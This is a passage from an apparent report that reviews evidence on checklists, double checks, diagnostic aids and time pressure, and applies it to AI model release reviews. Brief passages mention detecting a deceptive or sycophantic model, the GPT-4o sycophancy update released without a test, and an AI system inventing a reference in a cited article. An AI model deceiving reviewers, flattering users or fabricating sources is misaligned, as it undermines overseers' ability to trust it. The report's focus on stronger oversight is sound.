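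Poor use of the list is a more convincing explanation. After the first few months, Ontario's hospitals always reported using it in at least 98% of operations. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health argued in an editorial that such figures were unlikely to be true, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The ministry didn't require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals had some special programme to introduce the list. In the eight-hospital study, by contrast, each site had a local leader, support from its administrators and a visit from the main researchers.

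Results from a Dutch hospital illustrate why proper use matters and why its effect is hard to measure. Urbach and colleagues report that after the hospital made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. In those operations, the odds of death were about a quarter of what they had been before the checklist. When staff didn't use it at all, the odds were 57% higher than before. Skipping a checklist can hardly make surgery more dangerous than having none, so staff were probably skipping it in the most desperate cases. That would also exaggerate the benefit of completing it.

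Larger studies have found a much weaker link between checklist use and patient outcomes. *The Creation of a Pediatric Surgical Checklist for Adult Providers* summarises research on nearly 1.2 million operations in 48 Italian hospitals. Where staff followed the checklist more closely, patients had 12% lower odds of staying eight days or longer and 4% lower odds of readmission, but deaths were no less common.

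Training may account for part of checklists' success elsewhere. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, describes a small American study that separated the effect of training from that of the checklist. Adverse events affected 23.6% of earlier patients, 15.9% of those whose teams had only training, and 8.2% of those whose teams also used a checklist. Half of the fall came with training alone. However, the last group had only 73 patients, six of whom had an adverse event, and the study was not randomised, so the split could easily be wrong.

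Selective publication could also make checklists look better than they are. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting a checklist and three had significantly more. If each hospital had studied only itself, the six would have had a success to publish, and the three might not have published their results.

Some of those who introduced the checklist across Canada objected to the Ontario study's method and conclusions in an article published by Longwoods. One fair objection is that hospital billing and discharge records miss many complications. Urbach and colleagues accept that their records may have missed some changes, but point out that deaths are much harder to miscount.

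Most likely, several of these things are true at once. A hospital that adopts a checklist should probably expect a smaller drop in deaths than the near-halving in the eight-hospital study, but a team that uses one properly can probably gain more than the Ontario result indicates. The Ontario study may be more relevant to a developer, because a company that orders its staff to complete a checklist is in much the same position as the ministry.

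### Intensive care

Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that catheter infections fell after intensive care units adopted a safety programme that included a checklist. An English replication had weaker results, and CHECKLIST-ICU, a randomised trial in Brazil published in 2016, found no effect on deaths.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. An infection can follow directly from a skipped hygiene step, but patients in intensive care die of many causes that no checklist could have prevented. A checklist might work as intended and still have too small an effect on deaths for a trial to detect. A developer that judged its checklist only by whether serious incidents became rarer would have the same problem.

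### Working from a list in a simulated emergency

All of these studies concern planned routines, although some of the operations were urgent. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga, Bader and colleagues, 2013) tested checklists in simulated emergencies, where people have little time to read. Such crises are common in large hospitals but rare for any one clinician. Harvard Gazette's *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* explains that pilots use a checklist when an engine fails, but surgical teams normally rely on memory when a patient's heart stops.

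Seventeen teams from three hospitals managed 106 simulated crises, including cardiac arrests and massive bleeding. Each team had crisis checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest. The teams missed 6% of key steps with the checklists and 23% without them, according to *Study: Surgical Checklists Improve Safety in OR Crises* (Becker's ASC).

This trial is the most direct evidence that a list can help under severe time pressure. Teams missed about three-quarters fewer steps when they had the list. Each team worked both with and without it, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. The result also contradicts the worry that reading a list in a crisis wastes time needed for acting, at least when judged by whether teams complete the key steps.

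The trial counted steps that experts already agreed on, so it couldn't test whether a list helps a team facing a problem the list's writers never considered. The patients were also simulated, so nobody knows how many lives the extra steps would have saved.

### Ticking without checking

A completed checklist doesn't prove that every item was carried out. Levy and colleagues compared surgical checklists with what happened in the operating room and found that staff had ticked items they hadn't carried out. Dismukes and Berman observed airline crews in the cockpit and saw pilots omit items or answer them without looking at the instrument. Pilots train with checklists throughout their careers, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain these lapses.

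*Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article from the safety consultancy Human Reliability, describes what nurses on hospital wards jokingly called the "goldfish check". One nurse held up a bag of clear fluid and another confirmed from a distance that it was saline, though from there the second nurse could tell only that the bag had no goldfish in it.

People may check this way because the answer is nearly always the same. A nurse who has checked a thousand bags and found saline in every one expects the next to be saline too. The same could happen to a release reviewer who confirms for the twentieth time that the filters are switched on. Human Reliability recommends that people record something they can learn only by looking, such as the pressure on a gauge, instead of their initials.

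### Adding a second checker

Organisations often respond to careless checking by adding another person, but research on whether this works is surprisingly discouraging. Human Reliability summarises much of this research. An AI system helped with the article and invented a reference in an earlier version, so some details may be wrong.

A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether having two people check a medicine leads to fewer errors than having one. A 2021 study of children's wards by Westbrook and colleagues found that nurses followed the rule on double-checking more than 90% of the time. But the second nurse checked independently, without first hearing the answer from a colleague, in only 1% of cases. Compulsory double-checking made no significant difference to errors.

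When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, errors were slightly but significantly less common. This may be because a nurse who asks for help voluntarily has noticed something odd, such as an unusual dose, so the colleague looks for a particular problem. If so, that is another reason to let uneasy release reviewers request an investigation.

A 2023 review by McMullan and colleagues found only nine relevant studies outside healthcare, and none established that two checkers were better than one. In two aviation studies, pairs of pilots were no better than single pilots at noticing failures in automated equipment. In three studies of chemical manufacturing tasks, pairs did worse than people working alone. Most of the studies were small and used students, so they may have missed a real benefit.

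People may put in less effort when they know somebody else is checking too. Suppose a checker misses 10% of errors when working alone but 30% when a colleague is also checking. Two checkers will then together miss 9%, even if they miss errors independently of each other. The organisation has doubled the number of checkers to catch one more error in every hundred. If the second checker also hears the first one's answer, the pair could easily do worse than one careful person.

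### Too many lists

Each new checklist takes time, and people who have to complete too many start to treat them as paperwork. Alfred and colleagues call this checklist fatigue. They also warn of over-reliance, in which people assume that anything important must be on the list. Over-reliance is more worrying for a release review, because a tester who has completed every item may feel less need to mention a result that looked odd.

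Alfred and colleagues say that nobody has reported harm to patients from using a checklist, but a story in the Human Reliability article suggests that compulsory checks in general can do harm. After a patient elsewhere had liquid food pumped into the lungs, a hospital began to require an X-ray of every feeding tube before use. One woman then went without nutrition for more than a day because the radiographers hadn't got to her, and her doctor was furious. The rule protected patients from misplaced tubes, but in her case it acted like a false hold.

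Staff are also more likely to miss something on a longer list. If a release checklist has 40 items and staff complete each one 99% of the time, independently of the others, they will omit at least one item in about a third of releases. Cutting the list to the 10 most important items would reduce this to about 10%, but staff would have to remember the other 30 steps.

### Omissions at a release gate

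The trials show most directly that people with a list carry out more of the steps they already know they should take. A release review has many such steps. Somebody has to confirm that the model going to customers is the version the testers examined, that outside assessors have finished their work, and that an overnight alert will reach a person who can act on it. Staff could forget any of these during a busy launch, and a list would probably help them for the same reasons it helps surgeons.

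To decide whether a problem suits a checklist, Alfred and colleagues suggest asking whether people agree on what the task involves, whether it is repetitive, whether it has a limited number of concrete, achievable steps, and whether staff often miss critical ones. If any answer is no, they recommend looking for another solution. Confirming the model version is a suitable item if staff do sometimes forget it. "Make sure that the model is not deceptive" is unsuitable because experts don't agree on how to do it and nobody can say when they have finished. Reviewers could tick that item without having a way to find out whether the model is deceptive.

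Some steps are too important to leave to a checklist. A forcing function is a design that prevents the wrong action. Alfred and colleagues rank forcing functions above checklists, and checklists above policies, training or vigilance alone. For example, release software could refuse to publish any model file that differs from the one the testers used. Nobody would need to remember to compare the files, and reviewers would have one fewer item to check.

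The simulated crises are more relevant to alerts than to the release verdict. OpenAI staff with 30 minutes to rule out a breach will rarely have faced a real one, much like a surgical team whose patient's heart stops. A short read–do list for the first few minutes therefore seems well worth having. It would cover known steps, such as cutting the model's network access and saving the logs, but the staff would still have to work out what the model had done.

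A developer also needs to know whether people are using its checklists. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect use of theirs, and a company's own completion figures deserve similar suspicion. Outside auditors of procedure, like Anthropic's, could compare a sample of ticked items with system logs to find the ones that nobody carried out. With 12 releases a year and 40 items on the list, they would have 480 items to sample from, enough to measure a change in omissions within a year or two.

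## Checklists for finding faults in software and in diagnoses

Surgical and cockpit checklists mostly remind people to do things they already know how to do. "Confirm that the filters are on" is an item of this kind, since the reviewer knows what to do and can tell when it is done. Finding a fault is harder, because a reviewer told to "look for security flaws" still has to look in the right place, recognise a flaw and decide when to stop, and the flaw may not be on the checklist.

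Most of the relevant experiments come from software development and medical diagnosis, where researchers can give people a case with a known answer and count how many find it.

### Reading a software specification

*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) compared three ways of looking for faults in a requirements specification, the document that sets out what a program must do. Forty-eight graduate students worked in teams of three. Each student had two hours to inspect a specification alone, and the team then met to compile a joint list of faults. Every team inspected two specifications, one for a car's cruise control and one for a system that monitors water levels in a steam plant.

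Unguided teams had only a general classification of faults. Checklist teams also had questions drawn from industrial checklists, such as whether the document clearly defined all interfaces. In the third method, each team member followed a written procedure, called a scenario, for finding one class of fault. One member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

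Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The table gives the average share of known faults that the teams found.

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
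| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Scenarios did best in every column and the checklist did worst. Among students, the gap between the checklist and unguided reading could easily have been due to chance. The professionals did significantly worse with the checklist, but there were only four inspections per method, so this is weak evidence that checklists do harm.

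The professionals also found fewer faults than the students with every method. Most of each specification was in a formal notation that industry rarely used, and the students were taking a course in formal methods. Experience in software may have been less useful here than familiarity with the notation.

Scenarios gave each reader a procedure and also divided the work. Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, kept the readers' focus narrow and varied only the procedure. Their 43 graduate students found about as many faults with a focused checklist as with step-by-step scenarios, and preferred the checklist. If scenarios do help, the narrow assignment may matter more than the detailed steps.

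It isn't certain that scenarios help. In *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) repeated an earlier experiment using materials from its designers and found no advantage for scenarios.

They did agree with the original researchers that team meetings don't improve detection. Porter and Votta's professionals first noticed 5.0% of the known faults at the meeting, but their teams failed to report 6.7% that a member had already found alone. For students, the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked the finder out of reporting a fault, or that the finder forgot it or couldn't reconstruct it. Release reviewers could lose findings in the same way, so there is good reason to keep each tester's original notes with the agreed summary.

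### Asking developers to look for security flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people, mostly software engineers, 160 lines of code that let users register for a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws. The code wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

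The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. They asked one group only to review the code and told the other three to look for security flaws as well. Of those three, one also had a realistic checklist with 22 items, and another had a seven-item checklist tailored to this code. Both checklists included items that pointed towards the planted flaws.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the MD5 flaw |
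|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Look for security flaws, with 22-item list | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Look for security flaws, with 7-item list | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Participants in the study by Braz and colleagues found 12% of the planted flaws without the instruction and 54% with it, about four and a half times as many. Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio.

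Adding a checklist made no significant difference, but the groups were small. For the MD5 flaw, the true effect of adding the tailored list could plausibly range from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of about 28. More than two-thirds of the people who opened the experiment left before finishing it, so those who remained may have been unusually diligent.

Participants' explanations suggest why the instruction worked. Several people in the first group had been checking other things, such as structure and readability. Three said that finding the flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed that a separate security assessment would follow. A release reviewer could easily make the same assumption about another team's tests. The only person in this group who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about such mistakes.

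Participants who missed the MD5 flaw despite having a checklist usually did so because they lacked knowledge. One had considered the algorithm and thought it was a good choice. A checklist item can direct reviewers to the right line of code, but they must already know what is wrong with it unless the item also describes the flaw.

Telling reviewers that a flaw exists is an even stronger hint. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment by Braz and others in which developers often missed a well-known, easily detected vulnerability. Many of them found it once the researchers told them there was one, but they were also looking at the code for a second time, which may explain part of the improvement. Release reviewers can't be given this hint, because nobody knows beforehand whether the model has a serious fault.

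### Complex reviews and mental load

A checklist might also help by reducing mental load, the effort of keeping many things in mind at once. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) examined this with professional developers, who completed three code reviews without guidance, with a checklist or with a guided checklist. The checklist showed some potential to lower mental load, but developers under a higher load performed better. The researchers thought this might be because participants found few faults overall. Perhaps the people who found the most faults were working hardest. If so, a checklist that makes a review feel easier may not make it better.

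*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that checklists help in complex reviews but may lower performance in simpler ones, and that no strategy is best everywhere. It also reports that reviewers comment disproportionately on the files they see first. If testers all read the same folder of transcripts from the top, the early transcripts could get several opinions and the rest very few.

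*Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed experienced reviewers whom others had recommended as especially good and found that they follow no fixed routine, choosing how to understand and evaluate each change as they go. This flexibility can lead reviewers to rely too much on past experience. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking and brain-imaging study by Huang and colleagues in which developers often relied on familiar patterns or recent experiences when they assessed unfamiliar code.

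### Lists of possible diagnoses

Doctors have a similar problem when a patient's symptoms fit several diseases. One kind of checklist gives general advice, such as pausing to consider alternatives. Another lists specific diseases that could explain the symptoms.

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, compared two kinds of checklist with 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing from 30 tests such as X-rays and heart recordings. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group got a general prompt to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group got the same prompt and a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right answer for only three of the six patients. The researchers warned this group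 that the answer might not be on the list.

| Aid | Correct final diagnosis | Wrote down the right diagnosis as a possibility | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | not recorded | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| General prompt | 53% | 69% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the right answer | 75% | 89% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without the right answer | 43% | 66% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

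The general prompt had no significant effect on accuracy. Students who received it wrote down about four diagnoses per case, roughly as many as people in earlier studies who had no prompt. A list that included the right answer raised accuracy by 26 percentage points, apparently because more students considered that answer. They didn't order more tests or choose more relevant ones.

When the list lacked the right answer, accuracy was six points below the control group's. This could be chance, because the researchers' range for the difference, after adjusting for how hard each case was, runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 9. Students were significantly more confident than the control group with either version of the list, even though the incomplete one didn't make them more accurate. A release reviewer who has worked through a long list of hazards and found none might feel similarly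 reassured about a hazard that the list omits.

Whether such a list improves accuracy overall depends on how often it contains the answer. If it does so in a fraction q of cases, the average accuracy in percent is

43 + 32q

This exceeds the control group's 49% when q is above about 0.19. On these estimates, a list that contains the answer in one case out of four is worth having. If the true effects were at the pessimistic ends of the researchers' ranges (a gain of 11 points and a loss of 15), the list would have to contain the answer in at least 58% of cases.

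A list of familiar faults could plausibly meet either standard for a routine model update, but may meet neither for a model with a new capability. The calculation also counts every case equally. If the list omits the most harmful faults, it could raise average accuracy and still make the review worse.

### Easy cases, hard cases and experienced doctors

Kämmer and colleagues' cases varied widely in difficulty. Across all groups, 91% of answers were right for a patient with pneumonia and 28% for one with a dangerous heart rhythm. An earlier study by Shimizu and colleagues had found that lists of diagnoses helped only in difficult cases, but in Kämmer and colleagues' study the benefit wasn't limited to those. The difficult cases were also fairly typical examples of their diseases, so students probably struggled with them because they lacked knowledge. The results may not apply to experienced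 doctors or unusual cases, which are more like a release review of a new kind of model.

Other studies of specific checklists have had mixed results. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* summarises research in which clinicians used a checklist to review a diagnosis they had already made. They made fewer errors reading heart recordings and diagnosing heart-valve disease from a physical examination, and the relative benefit held at every level of expertise. But in *Diagnostic Errors*, lists of possible diagnoses made no significant difference to postgraduate trainees. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, found only four checklist studies. Two, both in cardiology, reported better accuracy, while a symptom checklist did no better than usual care.

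A checklist can also change which kind of error people make. *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* gave therapists written cases of possible mental disorders. Checklists made the therapists more accurate and more confident. Therapists who used them diagnosed fewer disorders that weren't there, but they missed more that were. This may be because people using a checklist of criteria don't make a diagnosis until they have ticked every box. A release checklist that defined deception by several criteria and required all of them could similarly lead reviewers to hold fewer releases by mistake but miss more cases of deception. That would be a worse result if missing deception does much more harm than wrongly holding a release.

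### When naming a fault helps

The two main experiments seem at first to conflict. Braz and colleagues found that a broad instruction worked well and specific items added little, whereas Kämmer and colleagues found that specific items worked well and a broad prompt did little.

The likely explanation is that people in the two experiments lacked different things. Many of the developers weren't thinking about security until the instruction directed them to it. Those who knew enough to recognise a security flaw then often did, but the checklist couldn't supply the knowledge that the others lacked. The medical students were already looking for a diagnosis, so a prompt to consider alternatives gave them nothing new to do. They needed the name of a disease they had learnt about but hadn't thought of. On this account, naming a fault helps when reviewers would recognise it but wouldn't otherwise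 look for it. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

It is less clear whether a list makes people worse at finding what it omits. In the student experiment on software specifications, readers with scenarios were no less effective than others at finding faults outside their scenarios. Kämmer and colleagues' students also wrote down the right diagnosis almost as often when their list omitted it (66%) as when they had only the prompt (69%). Braz and colleagues removed every ordinary bug they knew of from their code, so their experiment can't show whether reviewers concentrating on security would miss such bugs.

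Wrong suggestions may be worse than missing ones. Kämmer and colleagues cite evidence that correct computer advice improved doctors' reading of heart recordings, but incorrect advice could lower their accuracy. The same could happen with an AI tool that reads transcripts and suggests possible faults to a tester. As a precaution, the tester could record their own suspicions before seeing the tool's suggestions.

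There seems to be little direct evidence yet on whether AI assistance helps reviewers find more faults. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) asked developers about their experience but didn't test how well they detected faults. The developers reported that AI-written code had added to the burden of review, and they favoured responses in which organisations promote reviewing and improve the conditions for it. Only 31% had used or seen the simplest of these responses, which is to assign more people or hours to review.

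### Reading test results and transcripts

Reading transcripts before an AI release is like code review because a tester searches a long and mostly harmless text for a few lines that matter. Telling testers which kind of fault to look for will probably help them too, particularly if they would otherwise read for general quality. Interpreting test results is closer to diagnosis, because reviewers choose which tests to run and decide what could explain the results.

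But every specification, piece of code and patient in these experiments had something wrong. Because most transcripts have nothing wrong with them, testers may stop expecting to find problems, and a checklist that names a specific fault may also lead them to report it where it is absent. Braz and colleagues scored only whether participants found the planted flaws, so a reviewer who flagged every line would have scored very well.

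Some faults in a model's behaviour don't appear in any single transcript. A sycophantic model, which agrees too readily with users, may give a hundred answers that each look polite and reasonable. Code reviewers have a milder form of this problem when a defect is spread across several parts of the code, and *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* reports that working memory affects how well they find such defects. Counting is likely to work better than memory for a fault spread over hundreds of conversations, but someone first has to decide what to count. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update in 2025.

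A developer reviewing code can read all of it, but a transcript records only how the model responded to one set of inputs. If no tester tried the input that triggers a fault, even a reviewer who knows what to look for can't find the fault in the transcripts.

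## What time pressure does to reviewers and approval decisions

Even a tester who knows which fault to look for needs time to look, and most release reviews have a launch date. In some experiments, but not others, experts made more mistakes when hurried. Studies of real approval decisions provide stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Doctors who believed they were running late

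In three experiments from Alqahtani's doctoral thesis, senior trainee doctors in Riyadh diagnosed eight written cases on a computer. After each case, one group saw a message that they were falling behind, regardless of their actual speed. Markers gave 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one.

| Experiment | Doctors | Time per case, hurried | Time per case, unhurried | Score, hurried | Score, unhurried |
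|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, easy cases | 37 | 97 s | 108 s | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| First, complex cases | 37 | 191 s | 205 s | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Second | 42 | 96 s | 152 s | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Third | 75 | 86 s | 182 s | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The coloured progress bars in the first experiment didn't make the doctors work much faster, so it provides little evidence about hurrying. The second experiment added blunt text, such as a warning that the doctor was "much behind schedule". Those doctors spent 37% less time on each case and made 37% more errors. The third experiment produced the same kind of effect in a new sample. Time fell by more than half, but the score dropped only half as much as in the second experiment, so accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to the time lost.

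Hurried doctors in the third experiment also reported more stress and wrote down fewer plausible alternatives to their diagnosis. Alqahtani's analysis suggests that both contributed to the errors. This is tentative because the doctors reported both after finishing the cases, and those who had struggled might have remembered the session as more stressful. If considering too few alternatives contributes to errors, a list of possible faults might help a hurried reviewer in a way that crisis checklists, which cover known steps, do not.

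### Why other experiments found no effect

Norman and colleagues (2014) asked one group of residents to diagnose 20 cases quickly and another to work slowly and carefully. The fast group spent about 30% less time, yet both groups got 44% to 45% of the cases right. Monteiro and colleagues later ran a similar experiment and found no effect of speed. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning*, a review of such research, reports that their experiment involved 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors.

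The instructions may explain part of the conflict. Norman's team told the fast group twice to be accurate, whereas the instructions in Alqahtani's second experiment stressed speed six times and accuracy once. People told to be both quick and careful may cut out only the time they were wasting.

Norman's cases were also hard, and another minute to think won't help a doctor recognise a disease they have never learnt about. In Alqahtani's second experiment, the gap between hurried and unhurried doctors was no longer statistically significant on the four hardest cases. It was fairly close to significant, though, so time may have mattered there too.

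Experience may also protect people against time pressure. Alqahtani found no effect among the more experienced half of the doctors. That half contained only about 20 people, all still in training, so the finding is weak support for letting senior reviewers work in a hurry.

Research on chess suggests that even very good players benefit from time to think. Moxley and colleagues (2012) had players think aloud about chess positions and compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. Stronger players had better first moves, but both groups usually improved on them by thinking, in easy positions as well as hard ones. This only approximates a comparison of hurried and unhurried play, since someone who knows they have several minutes may mention a first move without much commitment to it.

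Chess players can use extra time to test a move by working out how their opponent would reply. Norman's residents had a fixed page of facts and nobody to ask. A release reviewer who spends another week rereading the same summary is in much the same position as the residents, while one who can run another test or question a tester is closer to the chess player.

The way a case is presented can also matter more than how much time reviewers have. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, the framing of a case affected whether emergency physicians identified a particular diagnosis, but time pressure had no detectable effect. A summary that calls a model a minor update could therefore mislead even reviewers with plenty of time.

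### Time to search for evidence

Time seems to help most when people have to find the evidence themselves. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* describes an experiment in which clinicians answered medical questions unaided and without a time limit, then tried again using a system for searching the medical literature. The researchers varied the time pressure in the second stage.

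| Time pressure while searching | Correct before searching | Correct after searching |
|---|---|---|
| High | 31% | 41% |
| Medium | 35% | 55% |
| Low | 36% | 65% |

Searching improved the least hurried group's results by 29 percentage points and the most hurried group's by 10. Everyone used the same search system, so a developer that buys better testing tools but allows too little time to use them may lose much of the benefit.

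*How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning* summarises interviews in which family doctors on out-of-hours shifts said they coped by dealing with the immediate problem, then stopping collecting information and making sure the patient had a reliable safety net. A small, reversible trial could serve the same purpose for a hurried release reviewer.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

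The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a much closer comparison to a release gate, because its reviewers decide whether a new product is safe enough to sell. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and the FDA aims to finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, and for others it was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. Missing the targets put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk.

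The average FDA drug review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001 after Congress set deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Approvals also bunched up just before the deadlines. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) estimate that a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen by a factor of twelve. Neither pattern existed before the deadlines.

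Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. According to In Vivo Blog (2008), FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said that the agency's own numbers were considerably different and that almost every approval comes at or just before the deadline. If he was right, the comparison group would be small and unusual.

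Carpenter conceded that the FDA had found mistakes but said the agency's records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that, in the original analysis, 14% of the drugs approved near the deadline later received a severe warning or left the market, compared with 3% of the others. After Carpenter corrected the errors and added newer data, the rates were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

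The finding held after the correction, but the higher rate was now three times the lower one, down from nearly five times. The corrected percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so moving a few drugs between groups would change the result noticeably. Only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's sample fell in the deadline group, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "almost every". The two sides may have counted deadlines differently for applications that companies had to resubmit.

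The 2012 study covers 337 drugs and defines the deadline group as those approved in the two months before the deadline. It adjusts for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and how many earlier drugs treated the same condition.

| Later event | Drugs approved just before the deadline, compared with others | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| New severe ("black-box") warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
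| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Some form of the drug discontinued | 1.5 times the odds (not significant) | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges come from the study's standard errors and are wide because few drugs are withdrawn. Deadline drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts.

Drugs that worried their reviewers could have taken longer to approve and caused more problems later, regardless of the deadline. But if that were the whole explanation, the drugs approved after the deadline should have done worst, and Carpenter and colleagues included those in the comparison group. However, these later drugs may have benefited from extra questions and data.

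In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the 2012 analysis. Nardinelli had also been among those who responded to the 2008 study. The deadline studies give fair reason to think that last-minute approvals carried extra risk, but little basis for estimating how much.

### Approvals in December

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) avoid some of these problems by comparing drug approvals at different times of the year. No drug regulator they know of is formally judged on its output for the calendar year, yet December accounted for 18.6% of approvals across several countries, while the other months averaged about 7% each. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the US, and before Lunar New Year only in China, Japan and South Korea.

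Cohen and colleagues think regulators hurry to finish pending reviews before the end of the year. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The excess was larger after Decembers that had an unusually high share of the year's approvals. Any effect of time on the market probably makes the excess look smaller, since a drug approved in December has had fewer months to accumulate reports than one approved the previous January.

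Cohen and colleagues found little sign that regulators save their hardest cases for the end of the year, or that companies time their applications to arrive when reviewers are busy. Drugs approved in December were no more chemically novel than others, and US drugs that would have been due in December if reviewed on time did not have more reported problems. Adverse-effect reports are a rough measure of harm, because doctors leave many cases unreported and popular drugs attract more reports. The US results held after the researchers adjusted for how widely used each drug was.

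Cohen and colleagues suggest that rushed regulators approve drugs instead of rejecting them because approvals count visibly as output, while a rejection brings immediate complaints from companies and patients. The harm from a bad approval may take years to appear, and nobody sees the harm that a good rejection prevented. Reviewers at an AI developer face similar incentives, except that the disappointed company is their own employer.

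Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that extra approvals made in a hurry could do some good if regulators are normally too cautious, but point out that this would justify looser standards all year, not just before holidays. One remedy they propose is to re-examine year-end approvals in January, before the drugs go on sale. A developer could do the same with a model approved in the last days before a launch, though the second review would help only if it could still delay the release.

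### Patent examiners and food inspectors

The economist Michael Frakes and the legal scholar Melissa Wasserman studied patent examiners, who are allotted less time per application when they are promoted. Because experience builds up gradually, a sudden change in behaviour at promotion is more likely to come from the lost time than from added experience. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer of the objections that take longest to write, and granted more patents.

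US law helps explain why examiners with less time granted more patents. An applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner can show a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant it. A bare checklist also defaults to approval, whereas under a safety case, a reviewer who runs out of time should hold the release.

Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel used food-safety inspectors' daily schedules to compare inspections at different points in the working day. Inspectors cited fewer violations later in the day, particularly when a visit was likely to run past the usual end of their shift. Kitchens are unlikely to be cleaner at those times, so the inspectors were probably missing violations or letting them go. The shift-end result suggests that hurry played a part as well as tiredness. These findings are a reason not to leave the most important transcripts in a release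 review until the end of a long day.

### Less evidence, poorer reading or a lower bar

Time pressure could produce more bad approvals in three ways. Reviewers may gather less evidence, interpret the same evidence less accurately, or approve on evidence they would normally find too weak. These problems need different remedies, since more testers would help with gathering evidence but would not stop a manager from lowering the standard to meet a launch date.

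Alqahtani's experiments are the best evidence that time pressure makes people read the facts less well, because every doctor had the same facts and none had to approve anything. The literature-search experiment mainly concerns gathering evidence, although hurried clinicians may also have misread what they found. Frakes and Wasserman observed both the searches and the verdicts, and showed that examiners gathered less. But because the legal default is to grant, gathering less would increase grants even if no examiner lowered their standard. Food inspectors' citations could have fallen because inspectors gathered less, misread what they found or lowered their standard.

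The drug studies can't separate them either. Carpenter and colleagues found that fewer drugs went to outside advisory committees after the deadlines began, and FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they rushed to finish drug labels at the end of a review. Both findings suggest that reviewers had less time for advice and careful wording. But neither study includes rejected applications, so it can't measure whether reviewers approved a larger share of applications. A hasty label might also make a drug do more harm, even if approving it was right.

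Shortening a test can easily lower the standard for release. Suppose 5% of models have a serious fault, and each day of testing has a 10% chance of finding it if it is there. Suppose also that reviewers release any model whose tests find nothing.

| Days of testing | Faulty models that pass | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 19% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 4% | 0.2% |

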